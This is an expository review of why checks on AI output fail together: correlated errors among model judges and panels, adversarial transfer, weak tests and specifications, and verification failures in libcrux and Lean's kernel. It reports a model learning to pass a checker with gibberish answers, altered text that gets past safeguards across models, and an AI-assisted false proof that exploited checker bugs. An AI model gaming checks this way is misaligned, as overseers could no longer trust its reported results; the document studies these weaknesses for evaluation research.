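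Shared errors also make model judges lenient. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. This link weakened when the researchers allowed for the accuracy of the models being marked, but it held for all nine judges. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

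Kim and colleagues tested models as judges by using each one's answers as the key for marking others. Every judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked their errors as correct whenever it had made the same ones. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong whenever its own answers were wrong. Choosing a judge from another company does not solve this if the two models make the same mistakes.

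### Panels and their best members

Kohli tested nine judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For three of the four tasks, 100 people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. Each test used 1,000 items.

| Task | Mean correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one statement follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
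| The same task with other statements (SNLI) | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which explanation is more plausible? (AlphaNLI) | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which of two replies is better? (RewardBench) | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of these they all chose the same wrong label, so 9.1% of the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong. Different prompts and settings barely changed the number of effective votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.9. Kohli also tried weighting the votes by accuracy and estimating each judge's typical errors. Reweighting cannot correct an item that every judge gets wrong, and no stable method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting.

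Ambiguous items may cause part of this overlap. If 55 people choose one label and 45 choose another, nine models that choose the second label are counted as making nine errors. But when Kohli kept only the items on which at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had just 2.7 effective votes.

Kohli also simulated independent judges whose error rates varied with how much people disagreed about an item. This explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on MNLI, or 13.5% when items were grouped more finely. However, an item that people find easy may be hard for every model trained on similar text. The result therefore shows that the models share difficulties that people mostly do not, but it doesn't show that their errors violate conditional independence, which would mean that they still tend to fail together when the item is held fixed.

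The comparison with the best judge is also a little unfair to the panel, because nobody can identify that judge without correct labels. The average judge scored 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel did better than a randomly chosen judge would have done on average.

The same happened in a test on Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The majority still beat 11 of the 15 models and was about ten points above their average. If the models had erred independently, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. When models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option.

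At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. The figure therefore doesn't establish Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group as a whole knew nearly all the answers but voting could not identify them. Some shared failures also came from the questions themselves, and a sixteenth model would have faced the same obstacles. Two of the ten hardest questions asked about a government resolution that the models had not received, and another had an error in one of its options.

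### Different makers and different designs

In Kohli's panel, judges from different developers were only slightly less correlated than judges from the same developer, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Using models from different developers may therefore do little to reduce shared errors.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why less correlation may not help much. They rewrite the covariance result for two checks in terms of correlation. If two judges miss shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, then

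joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two judges each miss 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims get past both judges. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that share to 8.2%, but reducing each judge's miss rate to 15% at the original correlation lowers it to 6.8%. Adding a more accurate second judge can therefore catch more false claims than adding a less similar one.

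Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models and five sets of true and false claims. They used probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes missed fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Pairs of probes jointly missed 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the models' written answers, but nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy.

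They also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. The method gives two models a pair of claims of which exactly one can be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have certainly shared an error. On three of the datasets, this gave lower bounds of 2% to 11% for the share of jointly accepted claims that were false. The actual share was 8% to 37%. The method missed the remaining errors because both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so neither contradicted itself.

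Judges with different designs can make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models on 5,003 judgments from seven benchmarks. The decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, while the language models reason before they answer. The researchers then picked 84 cases in which Jev was most confident but disagreed with human raters. The language models repeated Jev's answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. About 50% would have been expected from how often they gave the same wrong answer in similar cases. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%.

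Some of these cases may not have been real errors. Several people had rated 72 of Jev's 84 cases, and they disagreed on 62 of those. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, which would cause shared errors that changing the model could not remove. Even so, the overlap limits how useful the combination is. When Rao and Callison-Burch let a decision model settle the cases it was sure about and passed the rest to a language model, they saved money on most tasks. But accuracy never rose more than 2.7 points above the best single judge, and majority votes did no better.

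### Where diversity helped

The 21-judge panel at Amazon scored 95.2%, compared with 92.1% for its best single judge. Three different models with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%, so variety among models helped more than variety among prompts.

However, the reference labels favoured the panel. An AI system had written each listing to fit an intended label. If the panel's majority matched that label, as it did for 88.9% of products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted it without human review, so only a single judge could be marked wrong on those products. An expert later checked 400 of them and found 12 wrong labels, which implies that the panel had endorsed a wrong label for about 2% of all products. The best single judge would have had to label roughly three quarters of that 2% correctly to erase the panel's lead. That is unlikely for a judge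 whose errors are correlated with the others', so the lead is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

This panel beat its best member and Kohli's did not, even though the average correlation was similar in both. The difference is in how the errors were spread, because voting can correct errors that only a few judges make but not errors that all of them make. The Amazon audit found no errors in the 100 unanimous verdicts it checked, whereas 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong in Kohli's MNLI test.

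A panel can also be useful because its members disagree. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that searches for a proof of an open problem about sending messages over unreliable channels. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed each finished attempt, and all three had to approve it. In three of twelve reviews, Gemini approved an attempt that GPT rejected, so the system would have announced a solution three times if Gemini had been the only reviewer.

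This evidence is encouraging but thin. No expert judged the three attempts, and a second Gemini review might also have rejected them. Ten of the twelve attempts came from a run in which Gemini wrote the proofs, so part of the benefit may have come from not having a model grade its own proofs. The unanimity rule also hid a fault. Claude's review failed for technical reasons in ten of the twelve cases, and the system recorded each failure as a rejection, so no proof could have passed in those cases.

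*Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025) gives an example of the opposite mistake. Five judges, each with its own instructions, reviewed a wrong solution to a maths problem. One approved it without working through the steps. Another was assigned to check unit conversions, found none and approved it too. The other three caught the error, so the majority was right. But a panel made up mostly of judges with such narrow tasks could approve a solution that none of them had checked as a whole.

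Lifshitz and colleagues used panels like this to choose the best of 16 answers. For Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition maths, the panel's choice was right 66% of the time, compared with 59% for the most common answer and 62% for the choice of a single trained scoring model. But for GPT-4o, the scoring model did better than the panel, at 81% to 76%. The panel's errors also matter less when it chooses among answers than when it accepts or rejects a single one, because approving a wrong answer does no harm if a right one gets more votes.

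### Inputs that mislead many models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, often with a change too small for a person to notice. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) credits Szegedy and colleagues with showing this in image classifiers, where it was first observed. Researchers later found the same weakness in speech and text systems. An adversarial example transfers if it also misleads a model other than the one it was made for. Researchers had reported transfer between separately trained models by 2015.

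There is no widely accepted explanation for why different models share these errors, according to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). The cause matters when combining models because it determines which kinds of diversity might help. One theory is that models trained on similar data learn the same patterns, which usually predict the right answer but are easy to disturb. If so, changing the architecture would help less than changing the training data. Other theories attribute the shared errors to the geometry of inputs with thousands of dimensions, or to similarities in the boundaries models learn between one answer and another.

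A newer theory, from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues' *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), concerns how networks store information. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The representations then overlap, so a change aimed at one concept also disturbs others. Networks with similar overlaps would share weak spots. In small artificial settings, Stevinson and colleagues showed that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. They present their theory as an addition to the older ones, and superposition may be only one of several causes in large models.

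*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) points out that if two networks give the same output for every input, any input that misleads one must mislead the other, however differently they work inside. Real models match only approximately, but this explains why different internal designs do not protect against shared errors unless they also change behaviour. For example, altered text that gets past one language model's safeguards can work on others, whereas changes made directly to a model's internal representations usually do not carry over.

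Recent measurements suggest that the kind of similarity that lets an attack transfer between models depends on the type of attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared two types of attack on systems that detect faked images. Transfer depended more on whether the detectors were built on the same underlying network for one type, and more on whether they had learned from the same data for the other. Detectors that differ in only one of these respects may therefore still be vulnerable to the attack that depends more on the other.

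Making each model harder to fool can also make the models more alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that adversarial examples transferred weakly among ordinary image classifiers but more strongly among those trained to resist them, even when their architectures differed. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) suggests that this training teaches different models to rely on the same meaningful parts of an image, so a change to those parts can mislead them all. Hardening every layer in the same way may therefore reduce each layer's misses, but it may also remove some of the benefit of having several layers.

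Adversarial transfer differs from the overlap that Kim, Goel and Kohli measured, which they averaged over questions that nobody had designed to mislead a particular model. In the notation used earlier for two checks, the ordinary joint miss rate is Σ p(i)a(i)b(i), which weights each fault by how often it occurs. An attacker can choose the fault, so the relevant figure is the largest a(i)b(i) that the attacker can find. Two judges might share only one error in a million ordinary cases and still offer no protection against someone who can find that case and use it repeatedly. A low transfer rate in a test gives little reassurance because, as the deepfake study points out, it may mean only that the attack was made with a model unlike the target, and one made with a more similar model might succeed.

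## Rule-based checks: what tests, type checkers and answer matchers leave out

A rule-based check is a fixed procedure that always gives the same output the same verdict. A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A type checker rejects a program that adds a number to a name, and a static analyser searches code for known kinds of mistake without running it. A format validator might check that a date has a day, a month and a year. An answer matcher checks a model's final answer to a maths problem against an answer key.

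A unit test checks only what the program returns, so a confident explanation that would persuade an AI judge has no effect on it. But somebody has to write the criterion beforehand. As Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Free Checker*, a survey of checks for robots, the verdict is meaningful only where that criterion represents the task. A type checker accepts a program that adds two numbers it should have multiplied, and a format validator accepts the wrong date if it is in the right format. A rule-based check either always catches a given fault or always misses it (the fault's difficulty is 0 or 1), so a second run catches nothing new. It usually misses faults that its author did not foresee.

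### Right answers in the wrong form

One maths problem gives sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10 for acute angles α and β, and asks for β. The answer key has π/4, and a model answers 45°. These are the same angle, but a matcher that compares characters rejects 45°.

The rule's author could loosen it. Converting both answers to decimals and allowing a difference of 0.001 would accept 0.785, but also 11/14, which is wrong. Ignoring units would accept an answer that left out the degree sign, but also "3 minutes" where the answer is 3 hours. Both changes reduce false rejections but add misses. A rule that converts degrees to radians avoids this tradeoff, but it solves only this one problem, and the author has to think of it first.

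The example comes from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which compared rule-based and model-based checks on answers to problems from four mathematical datasets. The paper used GPT-4o's labels as the ground truth for whether an answer matched the key, and these nearly always agreed with the labels two people gave to 1,000 answers. The table shows averages over the four datasets.

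| Check | Correct answers rejected | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verl matcher (mostly compares text) | 14% | under 0.5% |
| Hugging Face matcher (parses formulas) | 7.1% | 0.5% |
| Small reasoning model, no special training | 23.9% | 2.5% |
| Small model trained to check answers | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Hugging Face matcher, then the trained model | 1.2% | 0.9% |

The last column depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with, so it is not a miss rate. If 30 answers in 100 were wrong, the Hugging Face matcher would miss about 1% of them and the trained model about 2%. Rules therefore missed fewer wrong answers than a well-trained model but rejected more correct ones.

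Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based matchers. The simplest rejected 14% of correct answers on average, which they give as the figure for rule-based matchers in general, and the other two rejected 7% to 8%. On general science questions, all three rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers. They also rejected more correct answers when stronger models wrote them. *TinyV* (2025) identifies ordinary language in the answer or the answer key as the main cause of false rejections. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared a standard matcher with 13 model-based checks and found that a strong model-based check matters most in training when the answers are hard to verify.

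The combination in the last row of the table is the opposite of a veto. The model checks only the answers that the matcher rejected, and an answer passes if either the matcher or the model accepts it. This reduces false rejections, but a wrong answer has to get past only one of the two checks.

Letting a model overrule the matcher's rejections is a serious weakness if the model is easy to fool. Huang and colleagues gave several models meaningless symbols, such as a single opening brace, to check as answers to 471 problems. One small maths model accepted them 44% of the time and a larger reasoning model 23%, though the largest general model accepted only 0.4%. The researchers also trained another model to pass a combined check, which included a checking model they had trained themselves. The model being tested eventually learned to answer with a lone brace or gibberish. The matcher could reject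 such answers, but the combined check still passed them if the checking model accepted them.

Even a matcher that compared meanings perfectly would depend on its answer key. CLEVER, a benchmark in the proof language Lean, comes close to this. A model writes a formal specification from an English description and must then prove it logically equivalent to a reference specification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that 80 of the 161 references were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's developers accepted all of these findings. On the 80 entries with sound references, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a defensible specification for 77 over two runs but could prove only 61 equivalent to the reference. Most of the others interpreted an ambiguous description differently from the reference. AI agents made the judgments about what was defensible, although the researchers inspected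 Claude's.

### What a passed test suite leaves open

A unit test covers only the inputs that its author chose. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in the Stanford-led position paper *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, illustrate the problem with a simple formula. If a bug affects a share ε of inputs, the probability that k random tests all miss it is

(1 − ε)ᵏ.

A thousand random tests would miss a bug that affects one input in 10,000 about nine times in ten (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). Good testers do better by choosing inputs that are likely to trigger bugs, but that helps only with the kinds of bugs they think of.

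A bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, shows how this happens. One function was supposed to list the derangements of a sequence, which are the reorderings that leave no item in its original place. The code compared each candidate with the sorted sequence instead of the original. This makes no difference when the sequence is already in order, but the code accepted [1, 0] as a derangement of itself, and the library's tests did not catch the error.

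*SWE-Proof* (2026) looked for similar gaps in fixes that AI agents wrote for real software. For each fix that passed every test in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, an auditor tried to write a new test that the agent's fix would fail and the project's own fix would pass. The auditor succeeded for 26.8% of them. Some of those fixes may be acceptable, since a fix can behave differently from the project's without being wrong. The auditor may also have missed faults in other fixes.

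### Passing tests and passing proofs

Amrollahi and colleagues want coding benchmarks to require proofs, because a proof covers every input that the specification allows. They gave successive Claude and OpenAI models 20 small tasks from Verina, another Lean benchmark. The share of tasks on which the models' programs passed the tests rose to 100% or close to it, while the share on which the models could complete a proof stayed in single digits. But the proofs were about the benchmark's reference programs, so the two rates are for different code.

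In a larger experiment, the tests and proofs did apply to the same code. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each wrote programs for 342 tasks. For every program that passed its tests, the model had 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, 50 attempts to prove it wrong. Of the 382 programs that passed, the models proved 66 correct and none wrong, leaving 316 (83%) undecided. Amrollahi and colleagues concede that most of these are probably correct, so the 83% mainly reflects how well the models could write proofs under those conditions and doesn't show that the tests missed many faults.

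Later results support that reading. In *P³* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models in the 20-task comparison, used Lean's tools to write and prove programs for 68.8% of all 189 Verina tasks. GPT-5.5 showed a similar gap on VeriContest, a benchmark of Rust contest problems. Its programs passed the tests for 92% of problems, but with one attempt each it produced an acceptable proof for only 14%. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems about the benchmark's 1,007 reference programs. It worked in Lean with feedback from the proof checker, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof.

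Developers can now often get a proof as well as a passed test suite for small programs with a written specification. Amrollahi and colleagues consider the main open problem to be software that spans many files, stores data that changes over time, or runs several processes at once.

### Checks written by the model they check

Rule-based and neural checks can miss the same mistakes, even though they work very differently, because AI models now write many of the rules. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and a model writes code that offers it only above £50. If the model then reads this code to write a test, the test may require a delivery charge on an order of exactly £50, and the faulty code will pass it every time.

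Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that tests models wrote after faulty code had a fault detection rate of 14%, significantly lower than that of tests written independently of the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found the same weakness in formal specifications. When a model-written specification let faulty code pass verification, this was usually because the model had followed the code instead of the requirement, and less often because the specification was merely too weak.

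Hiding the code from the test writer prevents this copying, but a model that misread a requirement once may misread it again. Tests also need the right expected output. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models received fault-triggering inputs and a description of the intended behaviour, but their tests detected at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code.

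Some model-written checks barely check anything. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) examined 14,320 attempts by models to write unit tests. About 72% produced a test that ran successfully and was not a placeholder, but others produced tests whose assertions could not reveal a fault. Wan and colleagues list cases in which developers tested model-written rules for robots only by checking whether the code would run.

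### Learning checks from labelled examples

One remedy is to correct the rules using labels from outside the model. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) automates this for small Python functions that each accept or reject an output.

1. A benchmark's own evaluator labels a collection of model outputs as right or wrong.
2. A language model writes several sets of checking functions.
3. The system scores each set against the labels and picks a promising one.
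4. The language model studies examples of that set's misses and false rejections, then writes up to three revised sets.
5. After 20 rounds of revision, the system returns the best set, which has between one and six functions.

Each set is graded by its F1 score, which is low if the set accepts many wrong outputs or rejects many right ones. GPT-5.4's first set for AIME, a maths competition, scored 38.8, and its best set after the search scored 80.1. If F1 is averaged over right and wrong answers, a check that rejected everything would also have scored 38.8. On ComplexFuncBench, which tests whether models call software tools correctly, GPT-5.4's score rose from 30.1 to 85.1.

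These gains are probably overstated, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka calculated them on the same examples that guided the search. They also applied the finished sets to another model's answers to the same problems. GPT-5.4's set for AIME still scored 74.8, but its set for ComplexFuncBench fell to 49.7, no better than its first attempt.

The low starting scores show that the rules a model writes unaided can be poor, and the improvement shows that outside labels can correct many of their errors. But the experiment did not measure whether models write checks that miss their own mistakes, because GPT-4.1 wrote the outputs in the search and other models wrote the checks. It also did not count how many faults both the Python functions and an AI judge would have missed.

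The finished checks also depend on neural models more than they appear to. A language model first extracts the information that the functions need, such as the final answer. One function in the best AIME set compares that answer with a "reference answer", which the model also extracts. If the model fills in that field by solving the problem itself, the Python code is only carrying out a neural check. In the best set for programming problems, one function looks for comments containing words such as "probably" or "maybe". Deleting those comments could let a program pass that check without changing what the program does.

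### Logical rules before, neural comparison after

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that helps an expert write damage reports on medical devices. It combines rules written by people with neural checks. Before a language model drafts a section, logical rules check that the input contains enough information. One rule requires the device's category, plus either its type and serial number, or the party involved and a description of the damage.

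After the model writes the draft, the system uses fixed patterns to compare the draft's dates, numbers and identifiers with the source. This can detect that "BF-1HTJO" ends in the letter O while the original, "BF-1HTJ0", ends in a zero. For ordinary sentences, the system relies mainly on a neural model that measures how close each sentence is in meaning to the source.

Sigloch and Benzmüller planted errors and ran each component 100 times. The logical rules caught every missing input, the patterns caught 83% of false dates, numbers and identifiers, and the sentence comparison caught 72% of false statements. The tests also included correct statements, but the published results don't include a false rejection rate, so we can't tell how many correct statements the system would wrongly flag at those catch rates.

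The HAIMEDA paper also concludes that its results confirm the methods complement each other, but it did not test this. The study never removed one component to see what the others would catch, and it did not measure how often all of them miss the same fault. The components mostly examine different things, so if the sentence comparison misses a false statement, as it did 28% of the time, the logical rules and patterns will seldom catch it. HAIMEDA therefore covers more kinds of fault than any one of its checks could, but there is no evidence that when one check misses a fault it should catch, another will catch it.

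The reported 30% time saving comes from one expert who wrote three reports with the system and three without it. With the system, drafting took half as long, but the expert's final review took twice as long.

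## Formal proof: the gap between a specification and the world

A test suite tries the inputs that somebody chose, while a machine-checked proof covers every input at once. The proof is about a model, a mathematical description of the program and of whatever it runs on. It also needs a specification, which usually has two parts. The precondition states what the program may assume about its input, and the postcondition states what must then be true of its output. If the checker accepts the proof, then

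for every input x in the model, if x meets the precondition, the program's output on x meets the postcondition.

A program can find the largest number in a list by storing the first number, then reading the rest in order and replacing the stored number whenever it reads a larger one. Nobody can test every list, because there are infinitely many, but proving the program correct takes only three steps.

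1. After one number, the program remembers the largest so far, because there is only one.
2. Suppose the program remembers the largest of the first k numbers. If the next number is larger, the program stores it. If not, the program keeps the old one. Either way, it now remembers the largest of the first k + 1.
3. Step 2 leads from one number to two, from two to three, and so on to the end of any list.

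A proof checker such as Lean confirms that each step of a proof follows by the rules of logic, but it cannot check whether the user wanted the largest number or the most recent one.

Faults can remain in three places even when the proof is valid. One is the theorem, which may differ from what people intended. Suppose a specification for sorting requires only that no item in the output be larger than the item after it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has nothing out of order. Requiring the output to be as long as the input excludes that program but allows one that returns only zeros. The usual specification also requires the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

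Another problem is unmodelled meaning, which covers anything that matters to people but appears in neither the specification nor the model. Even the corrected sorting specification does not limit running time, so a program could meet it by trying every possible order until it found the right one, though 20 items have about 2.4 quintillion orders. It does not cover units either, so a program could also meet it by comparing only the numbers in a list of weights where half are in pounds and half in kilograms. Misstated theorems and unmodelled meaning together make up the specification gap, the difference between the specification and what people need or what the world does.

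The third place is the trusted base, the software and hardware that the proof assumes to be correct. If a compiler mistranslates one comparison in the proved source code, the theorem about that code is still true, but the computer runs a different program.

### Theorems that require too little

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined what can be concluded when a checker accepts an AI-written program. They used Dafny, a language in which programmers write postconditions next to the code and an automatic prover tries to prove them. Using a method from an earlier paper, they had Claude Opus 4.7 write ten programs for each of 164 short coding problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition at all, and only 1.9% had one that referred to the accompanying specification.

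Dafny had still proved some things about these programs, such as that they would eventually stop. The example in the method's prompt had no postcondition either. It put the expected results in statements that Dafny assumes during the proof and checks only when the program runs. The low figures therefore reflect the design of the method more than Claude's ability to state theorems. As Vempaty and colleagues point out, a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification, so 1.9% is not the share of useful proofs. But most of the proofs placed no requirement on the program's answer, which the 99.1% figure alone does not show.

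Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects any program whose postconditions never refer to the specification. A program can satisfy that rule even when its specification is too weak. In their example, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only a result of zero or more, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. One remedy is to test the specification by running the postcondition on answers known to be wrong and checking whether it rejects them.

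Every program from this system had a machine-checked proof and had passed the examples in the problem description, but 11.5% failed the hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8% on another. These failures could have come from errors in the specification, the translation from Dafny to Rust, or the tests themselves. Still, the result supports keeping tests alongside proofs, at least when one model writes both the specification and the program, as Claude Opus 4.7 did here.

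A proof of this kind compares two descriptions of the same behaviour, the code and the specification. If a mistake in either one makes the code violate the specification, the proof fails, which can reveal the mistake. But the proof can still succeed if the specification requires too little, or if both contain the same mistake, as when a model copies a fault from the code into the specification.

### The dispute over libcrux

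In February 2026, a public argument arose over human-written specifications. The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library with formal proofs for some of its parts. One part implements ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. On 5 February, the security firm Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries.

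Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that the guarantees cover only the verified modules and that everything else needs careful review and testing. Bhargavan had seen the need for this with HACL*, an older library with about 135,000 lines of code generated from proved sources and 1,800 lines of unproved connecting code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, and users more often found bugs in the connecting code. Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code and that Cryspen would be very interested to hear of one.

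Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* answered with three. The simplest is a rounding error in the specification. ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits and later expands them again by multiplying by 3,329, dividing by 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, a program can add half the divisor before it divides and drops the remainder:

expanded value of x = (3,329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ, rounded down.

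The specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹, apparently because somebody had copied the constant from compression, where the divisor is 3,329 and 1,664 is correct. With d = 1, the specification expanded 1 to 2,496 instead of 1,665, and 0 to 832 instead of 0.

The specification also left out a conversion in the encryption step, so it added numbers in two incompatible representations. The remaining error was in a proof, where an auxiliary theorem stated that a set of 12-bit values, which can be as large as 4,095, all fit in a single bit. No checker could have accepted this, but the build system skipped slow proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that switched them on. Cryspen's status table nevertheless listed the module as fully verified.

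Trying to finish the proofs would have exposed the two specification errors. The code followed the standard and the specification did not, so no proof could have shown that the code matched the specification. Symbolic Software is therefore mistaken about these errors when it argues that even finished proofs would only have shown the code to be correct by the wrong definition. The firm also overstates the rounding error. It says the specification is wrong on every input at all five values of d that it lists, but at d = 11 the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including zero.

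The critics are right on the more important point, that a proof nobody runs is not a check. Bhargavan wrote that every change to the code must pass full verification again, which is hard to reconcile with a build that skips proofs by default. The claim that nobody had found bugs in verified code came before these three findings, and it remains true only if "verified code" excludes specifications and code whose proofs were skipped. A user reading the status table would not have known about those exclusions.

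None of the three errors made the ML-KEM code wrong, but other bugs did affect users. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), Symbolic Software's longer study, reports thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, though the two projects differed widely in how they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs routinely.

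Bhargavan also describes how a program whose output is proven correct can still leak a secret key through its running time, which the specification does not model. An attacker can sometimes work out the key by timing how long a computer takes to use it. Programmers therefore write code that takes equally long for every key, but a compiler may rearrange it so that the time depends on the key again. Cryspen does not prove that its compiled programs are free of this problem.

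### At the edge of the proved code

The attack on the Lean version of zlib in April 2026 fits the pattern Bhargavan describes, since both bugs the AI agent found were outside the proved code, one in the archive parser and one in Lean's runtime. The attack used 16 fuzzers, which ran for about 19 hours, and 48 hand-written files that imitated known attacks on zlib. kirancodes compares the outcome with a 2011 study of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. That study found no bugs in the compiler's verified optimisation steps but found some in its unverified front end.

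The clean result is probably due in large part to Lean itself. The main theorem is about recovering the original data, whereas the agent's tools looked mostly for crashes and memory errors. Lean prevents many memory errors even in code that has no theorems proved about it, and the agent attributed the library's safety to Lean's type system. A Lean version without theorems might have done nearly as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence of where faults remain than of how many the theorem removed.

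The runtime bug has wider consequences than the parser bug because it affects every Lean program that allocates an array of bytes. Two teams could write separate Lean libraries, prove both correct and still share this flaw.

### A false disproof that passed two checkers

In July 2026 Lean's kernel, the small program that verifies every proof, accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Ramana Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance and published it on 25 July. It had no mathematical value because it exploited a bug in the kernel.

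skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes de Moura's account of the bug at length. The kernel left out one check on a complicated kind of definition, so a badly formed expression could slip through. That was enough to derive a contradiction, and in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement. Three days after Kumar's publication, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour. Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the bug, because the front end, which prepares what users write for the kernel, would have rejected the expression. The disproof used a program to send the definition directly to the kernel.

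Lean users can guard against kernel bugs by running the same proof through an independent checker. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Another is lean4lean, which a project aims to prove correct.

| Checker | How it relates to the official kernel | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | | Accepted the disproof |
| nanoda, version a week old | Separate program | Accepted it because of an unrelated bug |
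| nanoda, current version | Separate program, with that bug fixed | Makes the check that the kernel left out, so it should reject the disproof |
| lean4lean | Its code for these definitions is a port of the kernel's | Has the same bug as the kernel |

The lean4lean result is expected of a redundant check, because copying the kernel's method also copied its mistake. The nanoda result is more surprising, because the two programs had different bugs and still accepted the same false proof.

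The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) concluded that independent rechecking had not been enough against this flaw. De Moura drew almost the opposite lesson, arguing that independent checking still works, since the disproof needed two distinct bugs in two programs, but that users need current versions of both programs. Lean (2026) gives the same advice in the release notes for the fix and promises more independent checkers.

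De Moura's argument is strong for honest proofs, since an accidental mistake would rarely trigger two unrelated bugs at once. The Collatz disproof deliberately triggered two, using an expression that the kernel failed to inspect and that the old version of nanoda would accept. A second checker makes such an attack harder, but an attacker who can study both programs needs to find only one combination of bugs that works.

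The timing suggests another possible link between the two checkers' failures. Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer fixed it, a week before the kernel bug was reported. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the earlier report. If it had, publishing one checker's weakness helped someone defeat both. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggests instead that models capable of finding such bugs had recently become available, which would expose weaknesses in every checker at about the same time.

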